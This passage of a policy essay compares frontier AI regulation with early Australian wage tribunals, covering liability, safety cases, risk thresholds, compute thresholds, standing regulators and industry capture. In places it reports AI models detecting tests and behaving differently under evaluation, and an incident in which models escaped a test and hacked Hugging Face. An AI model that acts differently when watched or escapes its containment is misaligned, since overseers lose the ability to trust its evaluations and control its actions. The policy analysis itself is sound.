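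McNerney's amendment of April 2025 removed most of the reward. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence. By January 2026 a Senate floor analysis no longer listed any protection from liability among the bill's provisions. TechNet, a technology industry group, then complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

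SB 813 became law in a much weaker form. It drops the proposed standards commission and gives the work to an existing state agency, which has until 2028 to decide how private organisations can qualify to assess AI systems. Developers don't have to use these organisations. If a model harms somebody, an audit that followed the right standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, which is close to what the consumers' lawyers thought the law already allowed. This gives developers much less reason to seek an audit than McKay had to spend weeks before Higgins.

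Protection from lawsuits was a poor substitute for the tax exemption. A wrong approval by Higgins would have lost the government £6 a machine, whereas a certifier who wrongly approves an AI model deprives the people it injures of compensation. The protection is also least useful to a developer in a catastrophe, because paying even a small part of the damages could bankrupt the company.

Permission to sell the model would be a much stronger reward. A tribunal could forbid release until the developer had proved its case. Higgins could not go that far, because a manufacturer could always pay the tax and ignore him. But a ban on sales would not cover a model that the company uses only for its own work. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make decisions about internal use. A tribunal worried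 about a model escaping, or helping to build a more dangerous one, would need power over internal use too.

### Can one model's case settle another's?

Higgins's schedule worked for other factories because a blacksmith's job was much the same in all of them. AI models differ more, and they can change after approval. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, other people can retrain it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's older models with less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore proves little about the altered versions.

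Even small changes by the original maker can add up. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing got its 737 MAX certified as a variant of the existing 737, which spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down, and during development it gave that software more power and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor readings then caused two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

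They recommend treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof", with fresh evidence for each more capable generation of models. Their examples are all famous disasters, so we can't use them to estimate how often it is safe to rely on an earlier approval. Still, the advice seems right for models that can gain important new abilities within a year.

Feakins and colleagues go further and object to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed standards, because each case should fit one system and change with it. Taken literally, this would rule out the Harvester method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests a compromise, with reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence. A tribunal could require every developer to answer the same questions. Its first case would then settle the method for later applicants, but each would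 still need its own results.

### Can anyone measure the risk?

Higgins set the 1907 wage in shillings, and everyone knew what a shilling was worth. The household budgets he used were incomplete, but his inquiry did not change the price of bread. Testing an AI model, however, can change how it behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models can now tell a test from real use and adjust accordingly.

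They also argue that the safety claims with the most serious consequences are usually the hardest for outsiders to check. Researchers can normally rerun a test of a model's image recognition. But when a developer reports that experts found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, it rarely publishes the tests or explains how much help would have counted as dangerous. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since the tests might help an attacker. They propose letting approved reviewers see such evidence in private, and barring developers from justifying a release with evidence that no outsider can see.

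Other industries have numerical limits for tolerable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per hour of flying. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Under a principle common in safety engineering, a risk in between is subject to an open standard: it is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

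Frontier developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. When a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a weapon, the developer must add safeguards. Reaching a threshold shows that harm is possible, but not how likely or severe it would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on whether it stated numerically how severe and probable a harm it would tolerate. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, found that the newer frameworks of five leading companies still sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

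Developers often describe risk in words rather than numbers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". The disclosure was useful, but a tribunal would not know whether "low" meant 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

Some companies avoid the question by measuring *marginal risk*, which is how much riskier a new model is than something already in use, such as a competitor's model. This resembles Higgins's decision to base the wage he set on what other employers paid. The danger is that small increases add up, because the baseline changes with each new model. If each model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first.

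Experience won't provide a reliable number soon either. Ten years will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe if the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, but that will also happen about a third of the time if the chance is 1 in 10. Workers can complain the same week if their wages are too low, whereas a tribunal that tolerated far too much AI risk might look successful for a decade.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power estimate the risk of an accident by splitting it into steps and estimating the probability of each. AI researchers have begun to do the same. They pick a scenario, such as criminals using AI to extort money from small businesses, estimate how often each step would succeed without AI and how much a model would help, and combine the results. Ziosi and colleagues describe work applying this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber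 Threats* (2026) tries to base thresholds on similar probabilities. Cyberattacks are a good place to start because there have been so many of them, whereas nobody has comparable data on models escaping human control.

It is also unclear how to add different risks together, or whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise safe. A tribunal could avoid adding them up by ruling on each risk separately, much as Higgins set a separate rate for each trade.

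The lack of an agreed level of risk is probably a much smaller problem than working out whether a particular model is below that level. Nobody had agreed on a labourer's proper standard of living before the Harvester judgment in 1907 either, and aviation has a numerical risk level because a regulator chose one. The Commons business committee found that nobody in Britain had defined acceptable harm from AI, but a government could define it if it were willing to take the blame. When assessing a particular model, a tribunal could roughly estimate the risk of some kinds of cyberattack, but it would mostly be guessing about loss of control.

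### An invented hearing

The following case and its numbers are made up. An Act forbids the release of a frontier model unless the developer proves to a tribunal that the model is "acceptably safe". For cyberattacks, Parliament has defined this as adding no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that causes over $1 billion in damage. A company called Alder applies to sell its new model, Alder 4, to the public through its own servers. The tribunal must decide whether the release would stay within that limit.

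Alder submits a safety case built on four estimates. The Act provides for a public advocate because future victims can't represent themselves, and the advocate hires an outside tester to check the estimates. The tribunal examines the most sensitive tests in private and publishes a summary.

The outside tester spends longer trying to get around Alder's safeguards and succeeds three times as often. Alder replies that it could sell only to businesses whose identity it has checked, and produces records from an earlier model showing that this cuts serious attempts at misuse by 90%.

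| Estimate | Alder, public release | Outside tester, public release | Business customers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse each year | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of those that produce an attack the user couldn't have made otherwise | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those attacks that cause over $1 billion in damage | 1 in 250 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 250 |
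| Expected disasters a year | 0.0008 | 0.0024 | 0.00024 |

The limit is 0.001, so Alder passes on its own figures and fails on the tester's. The weakest figure is the 1 in 250, which both sides took from a survey of experts whose answers ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With the tester's other figures, that range puts the risk of a public release between 0.0006 and 0.006. Alder has the burden of proof and can't show that the risk is below the limit, so the tribunal refuses a public release.

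For release to business customers, the figure is 0.0006 even using the most pessimistic expert's answer. The tribunal allows this release on condition that Alder keeps the weights secret, reports any serious misuse, and applies again if it retrains the model, weakens the safeguards or connects the model to new tools.

A second developer, Birch, applies a month later. It may rely on the four-part calculation and on the length of testing that the tribunal accepted. If its identity checks are at least as strict as Alder's, it may also assume that they cut misuse by nine-tenths, unless the public advocate shows that its customers are different. It may not use the 6 per cent figure, because that describes Alder's safeguards, and a quiet first month for Alder 4 is not evidence about Birch's model.

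The tribunal could not use this calculation to decide whether Alder 4 might escape its developer's control, because nobody could honestly supply the figures for the table. It would have to consider how Alder trained and monitored the model, hear experts who disagreed, and decide with much less evidence than Higgins had about the price of food.

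## Would a standing body keep up with frontier AI better than a statute?

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and legislators have mostly done this by the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains the appeal of these thresholds. A company can estimate the computing before training starts, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained or even released it. The data centres are also hard to hide, and the thresholds spare smaller developers the paperwork.

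Inflation made Higgins's seven shillings buy less each year. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, but in the opposite direction, because better training methods let the same amount of computing produce a more capable model. Belfield assumed in 2024 that progress would keep depending on ever larger training runs. He said that governments meant to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few models, and he accepted that his argument would weaken if algorithms improved significantly.

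### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's training records in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same post, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

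"Most" allows for exceptions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that an Anthropic model from earlier that year took about three times the Californian threshold.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes a company a "frontier developer" once it starts training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But most of the developer's duties apply only to models above that threshold. It must publish a report before releasing such a model and notify the state of serious incidents involving it. For smaller models, the Act only encourages it to report incidents. Anthropic could therefore have to report on its largest model but not on a slightly weaker one below the threshold, even if the weaker one could do more than any model on sale when the Act passed in 2025.

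Under the Act, a company must count the computing used for a model's original training and all later changes, so it can't avoid the Act's requirements by splitting one big job into several small ones. But the definition doesn't mention computing used for experiments, or for having a large model write training material for a smaller one.

The EU's lower threshold probably catches more of the Claude models. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, however little computing it took to train. Officials have to decide to use that power, but it doesn't go out of date as a fixed threshold does.

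Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, 机器之心 reports. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied in a post that a draft bill with that threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That estimate is far too high for most Claude models, according to Kaplan, but Sacks has a point about the long run. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations, and many of their models will be far from the frontier. California's minimum of $500 million in revenue limits this problem.

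### What a slow revision costs

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. If so, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take a sixth as many operations a year later, and a thirty-sixth as many after two years. The table shows how far a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall out of date before its next revision, with the wages boards' two speeds for comparison.

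| Time between revisions | Operations that would match the original 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| Three months | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4.6 years (the boards from 1907) | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 22 years (the boards before 1907) | about 10⁹ |

The last row is absurd, since a phone can do a billion operations in under a second. No trend like this can last 22 years. But even the boards' faster pace would be far too slow for AI. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over 700 times the figure for 4.6 years.

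Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. By the same arithmetic, the equivalent of its threshold had fallen to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by the time of Kaplan's post, close to the threshold Anthropic wants. A legislature that adopted 10²⁵ now would roughly restore the original standard, but by next December that threshold would be six times too high.

The calculation depends on some shaky assumptions. It assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a law with a fixed annual cut could also fall behind. It assumes that new methods help small and large training runs equally, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help large runs much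 more, so the savings on a smaller model may be well below sixfold. It also treats equally capable models as equally dangerous, although one might have much better safeguards.

Whether the threshold should fall at all depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover every model as capable as the best of 2025, they need to keep lowering it. If they want to cover only the most advanced models of the day, they may need to raise it as companies spend more on training. California's legislature chose the second aim. In the Act's opening findings, it describes tracking the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, and concedes that models behind the frontier may one day need another law. Elected politicians should probably make this choice, which can't be settled by a formula.

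### A board that would have reset the number

California has considered having a standing body make the revisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a June 2024 version of the bill that would have created a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed one member each from the AI industry, the open-source community and academia, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other two. A division under the board would have had to issue a new compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out many of its stricter requirements.

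Under SB 53, by contrast, the Department of Technology only gives advice. If it recommended a lower threshold and legislators passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would take effect in January 2028, since ordinary California bills take effect the January after they pass. By then, on the sixfold assumption, the equivalent of the 2025 threshold would be less than 2 × 10²⁴. The division could have lowered the threshold by regulation much sooner, which is the clearest advantage a standing body would have.

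The bill would still have kept the division from covering any model that cost less than $100 million to train, because only the legislature could change that figure. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year and the price of computing stays the same, a model that cost $100 million to train can be matched a year later for about $17 million. The bill would not have covered that second model, however often the division lowered its compute threshold.

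The annual deadline matters as much as the power, as the wages boards' long idle periods suggest.

### What would the index measure?

The Arbitration Court spared itself many hearings by tying the basic wage to prices, and a similar formula could adjust a compute threshold:

threshold = 10²⁶ ÷ (training efficiency now ÷ training efficiency in 2025)

If efficiency doubled, the threshold would fall to 5 × 10²⁵ without a vote. But efficiency is hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability score for each model. It compares these scores with the computing used for each model to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. The Commonwealth Statistician could send somebody into a shop to check the price of butter, but AI companies often keep their computing figures secret, and Anthropic says outsiders have usually guessed too high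 for its models. If outsiders overestimated by more for recent models than for old ones, efficiency has been rising faster than the estimates suggest.

A regulator could set the threshold on a capability score instead of computing operations. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that one extra point on such a score does not always represent the same increase in capability. This would be a serious problem for a formula that added safeguards for every extra point, but less so for a simple cut-off, which requires only that models above it are more capable than models below it. The bigger drawback is that nobody can score a model until it exists, so the regulator would lose the main advantage of counting operations, which can be estimated beforehand.

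In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, *pretraining loss*. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan argued that loss works well as a research tool but badly as a limit. It doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than its GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

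Developers could also manipulate loss easily. According to 机器之心, Kaplan pointed out that a company could make its loss look worse by changing how it finishes the first stage of training, without harming the product it sells. To look worse on a broad test of capability, it would have to sell a worse model or lie. The price index did not have this weakness, because a manufacturer could not lower his wage bill by claiming that bread cost less than it did.

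Kaplan's last objection was that limiting the first stage of training would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a misaligned model. His evidence for this is weak, because although four Claude models behaved better in an automated audit the stronger their first stage was, the best-behaved one also showed the most awareness of being tested. Kaplan also works for a competitor of OpenAI. The numbers for GPT-4.5 and o3 are much harder to dismiss.

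Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI research it does by itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives initial related figures on AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. No formula combines these measures into one number, so somebody would have to weigh them against each other, as the Fair Work Commission's panel weighs inflation against the needs of the low paid. A permanent body with expert staff could do that far better than a legislature.

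### How a test wears out

A capability score also needs new tests all the time. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, took more than six times as long, on average, to write a standard.

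Suppose a statute of July 2025 had covered any model that scored above 50 per cent on Tier 4. It would still cover today's leading models, but it would also cover more of the weaker ones each year, and so would become too broad. Using the test to decide how many safeguards each model needed would be a bigger problem, because the test can no longer distinguish between two models that both score 98 per cent, even though they may differ enormously in what else they can do.

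Other areas besides mathematics have this problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A legislature can require a developer to pass "appropriate tests", but somebody still has to write new ones and keep them secret from the models' trainers. A standing body could do this continuous work only if it had the money and staff.

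### The case for leaving it to legislators

Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and under a statute they know the rules before they start. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can work out in advance if the law will cover it. A body that changed the threshold every quarter might change the rules when a company was halfway through a run. It could give six months' notice of each change, but on the sixfold assumption the threshold would fall behind by a factor of about 2.4 in that time.

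Legitimacy is a stronger reason. Higgins's protest about having to make a political decision applies even more to AI safety standards, because deciding how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear is more political than setting a labourer's wage.

Statutes also tend to last. In 2023 President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A standing body without a statute behind it would not be much safer from revocation. But a lasting statute can also preserve bad choices. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report, expects California's early decisions, such as which companies to cover, to shape its approach for years, much as the seven shillings of 1907 shaped later wages.

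Legislatures can also move fast when they want to. Britain's parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, and gave most of it a two-year limit. Australia's took three days to abolish the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal. But such speed usually depends on an obvious emergency. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, then asked California to toughen it after OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident gave legislators a warning, but the next one might do damage that no amendment can repair.

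### Mistakes nobody can undo

Revising a standard quickly helps less when the harm from a mistake can't be undone. An underpaid worker can get back pay, but nobody can compensate people killed by an engineered epidemic. A developer also can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a revised rule would only affect the next model.

Waiting for proof is therefore riskier than it was for wages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an international scientific report warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible". The Arbitration Court could leave a doubtful wage in place until the next hearing, but if an AI tribunal did the same with a doubtful safeguard, it might be too late to prevent the harm.

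Strict rules can also do lasting harm. Not all the truckers who lost their businesses in 2016 got them back after the Tribunal was abolished, and needlessly delaying a useful medical model could cause deaths. But these harms usually build up slowly enough for a body to notice them and relax the rules, so it seems sensible to make tightening easier than loosening. A standing body could impose an urgent safeguard before holding a hearing, but remove one only after a hearing. The legislature could also set a minimum that the body may exceed but not lower, as South Australia's parliament did with its living wage in 1912.

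### Planning the revisions in advance

Policy researchers use the term *planned adaptation* for rules written with a scheduled review and a way to gather evidence for it in the meantime. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) sets out a detailed version for models that developers use internally. It draws on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks with riskier loans to hold more capital. Under Mehta's scheme, riskier models would need more testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment.

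One of his measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training computing × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. In an invented example, one model took 10²⁶ operations but has an autonomy of 0.2 and a reach of 0.1, so it scores 10²⁶ × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 × 10²⁴. A second model took only 3 × 10²⁵ operations but has an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.8, so it scores about 2.2 × 10²⁵. The smaller model is therefore rated about eleven times as risky, whereas a plain threshold of 10²⁶ operations would rank the larger one as riskier.

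The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more when the testers are independent or have deeper access, and an hour with the model's full weights counts five times as much as an hour with only the public service. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Safeguards would normally follow recent trends in these measures, over weeks or a few quarters. If a model crossed a danger level the regulator had already announced, tighter controls would start immediately. Mehta also wants an index of how fast the whole industry is advancing, so that requirements rise during a surge. The regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could depart from it. Developers would report on standard forms, which the regulator would revise at least yearly, and sooner if a new kind of danger appeared.

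Much of this addresses problems the wage tribunals had. The annual review deals with boards that didn't meet, and the announced danger levels would prevent a repeat of Higgins's decision to wait in 1915. But Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, and proposes a voluntary pilot because no American agency yet has the power to run the scheme. He also scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous model, so the scores wouldn't change if every company's models became twice as autonomous. The computing figure or the industry index might reveal the change, but a regulator who looked only at the autonomy scores would miss it.

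Mehta's regulator could at least overrule the index publicly. An AI regulator will probably face conditions its formula was not designed for, as the Arbitration Court did in 1931. It would help if the law already specified who may depart from the formula and required them to publish their reasons.

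## Would AI companies or governments come to control the body?

A company that loses an argument over a statute may wait years for another chance, but it can go back to a standing body whenever the body meets. This flexibility makes the body useful, but it also gives companies more reason to lobby it. Governments have the same incentive, and they may also choose the body's members and fund it.

Each wages board drew its members from two organised sides that both knew the trade. For an AI board, company representatives would be easy to find, but the other half of the seats would be hard to fill.

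### Who would sit opposite the companies?

The closest equivalent to a bootmaker on a wages board is probably someone who trains AI models. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People like these know which tests their company skipped and which results worried their colleagues. But a researcher who owns shares in the company may lose money from a stricter safety rule, whereas a bootmaker gained from a higher minimum wage. The signatories also have no union to nominate a board member and protect her if she votes against her employer.

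An employee could hardly rule on her own company's model, and she might gain from blocking a competitor's. The expert groups in Mehta's scheme would include company engineers, government evaluators, academics and people from non-profit groups. The engineers would serve in rotation and have to step aside when they had a conflict of interest.

Unions are well organised, used to bargaining, and familiar with how employers use AI, but few unions could judge whether a model might help somebody make a weapon. They care mainly about jobs, so a union representative might accept weaker testing in return for a promise about redundancies, which could benefit the union's members but leave everybody else worse off.

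Insurers make money by estimating risks correctly, which is close to what the body would need. But an insurer whose payout is capped at $100 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to care about the difference. Insurers also lack data on AI, and in 2025 several large ones asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. An insurer with a seat on the body might also vote to make insurance compulsory even if that did not make models safer.

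Campaign groups have the clearest interest in strict rules, and some employ good lawyers and engineers. They also attract donations and attention by warning of danger. Unlike union members, who can vote out an official who makes a bad deal, the public can't remove a campaigner who claims to speak for it.

Independent scientists could assess the technical evidence, but many rely on AI companies for research money, access to models or future jobs. METR, for example, could check Anthropic's unpublished evidence in 2026 only because Anthropic shared it.

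No single group has all the necessary knowledge, organisation and incentives. It might be sensible to seat scientists and a public advocate opposite the companies, give employees a confidential way to submit evidence, and consult unions and insurers on the matters they understand. Access to information, which tripartism would guarantee, would probably matter more than the number of seats, because members need to see the test results to vote well.

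### Evidence of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen raised agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence over academics, nine mentioned control of information, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status technologists. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

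These numbers measure what well-informed people feared in 2024, when there was very little AI regulation to capture, but not how often the companies succeeded. Lobbying counts are also weak evidence of capture. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that 648 companies lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. But many were ordinary businesses that wanted to use AI, and some may have wanted stricter rules.

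*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examined the drafting of the EU's code of practice. It found that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they could vote for questions with an emoji. Between drafts, the chairs moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess to an optional list.

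The report comes from groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. Separate workshops were also reasonable, since the developers had to carry out the code and knew what was feasible. The chairs may also have made the change on its merits. Meta refused to sign the final version, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. Still, a tribunal that gave one side private meetings with the judge would struggle to persuade the other side that the hearing was fair.

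### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

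Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer. The developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would start when the assessment ended, which might be long after the danger began. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the model.

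*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects safety advocates' objections to almost every step. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, pointed out that the draft didn't require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

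The draft would also have made the standard hard to change. The Commerce Department could never have set requirements for evaluators or defined what counted as a safe model. Because the draft would have overridden many state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Yet Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the rival FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

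Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces much of the reply. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that somebody had to prevent abuse of the power to halt a model. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut a model down, but he offered only further discussion on blocking models.

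Cimino compared the blocking power with emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is very critical of the draft, answered that American officials can get a temporary court order against a workplace hazard without warning the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone further than they should have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he admitted that the language on state laws was too broad but said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

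Anthropic's draft looks more like an attempt to limit what a regulator could do to the company than an attempt to burden smaller rivals with paperwork, because those rivals could easily afford cheap audits by self-certified evaluators. Hashim thinks so too, and traces the attempt to Anthropic's treatment by a "capricious executive branch". The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

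That history gives Anthropic a better reason to prefer a judge than its critics acknowledge, since federal judges have life tenure and the commerce secretary doesn't. It doesn't justify evaluators without standards, or a rule that only Congress could update. The episode also shows the value of an open hearing. The critics could answer Anthropic only because somebody leaked the draft, whereas a company seeking the same terms from a tribunal would normally have to ask for them in front of its opponents.

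### David Sacks's charge

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, described the November plan for legislation by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of a "strategy based on fear-mongering".

Amodei answered the 2025 charge by saying that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense to damage them. He also noted that the company had backed California's SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. The second argument is stronger, because Anthropic can value start-ups as customers and still welcome having fewer that train their own models.

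Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability has the advantage of creating no permanent regulator for a company to capture, but a lawsuit would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Sacks also thinks the danger is smaller than Amodei does. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says that fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

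*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026. Their agreement doesn't settle the argument. They may have been alarmed by the same evidence, and they may also have liked the idea of a mutual pause in a race that costs each of them a fortune. We can't know their motives, but we can ask whom each proposed rule would help.

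### Which rules would favour the leaders?

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a new audit rule costs every frontier developer $25 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but about 4 per cent for one earning $600 million. Victoria's large brewers hoped to gain in the same way from a minimum wage that they could already afford. A revenue threshold removes the burden from the smallest companies, but those just above it still bear the burden, and the threshold may discourage others from growing. Mehta would increase the requirements gradually with a developer's size and the abilities of its models, and keep small and open-source projects free of heavy compliance.

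Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, by contrast, would set back the companies with the strongest models most, because they gain most from using one model to build the next. If a competitor is four months behind and has no comparable model to hold back, making the leader wait 75 days could remove more than half of the gap. But once the competitor had a much stronger model of its own, it would have to wait too. The rule might slow the leaders down without letting anyone overtake them, but it would do little to keep new companies out. Sacks's charge therefore fits an expensive audit much better than the wait.

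Developers who publish their models' weights have the most to fear. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this with a copy running on a stranger's computer. Requiring every developer to be able to shut its model down would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model the rule covered, and would remove some of Anthropic and OpenAI's cheapest competition.

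Such a rule could still be right, because the same lack of control makes a dangerous open model more dangerous. But a tribunal could at least ask the rule's supporters to show that no less restrictive rule would work. A less restrictive rule might let a developer publish weights after outside testers had tried and failed to retrain the model for a dangerous task. This could allow the release of weak models, but probably not very capable ones.

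### Companies that leave, or never arrive

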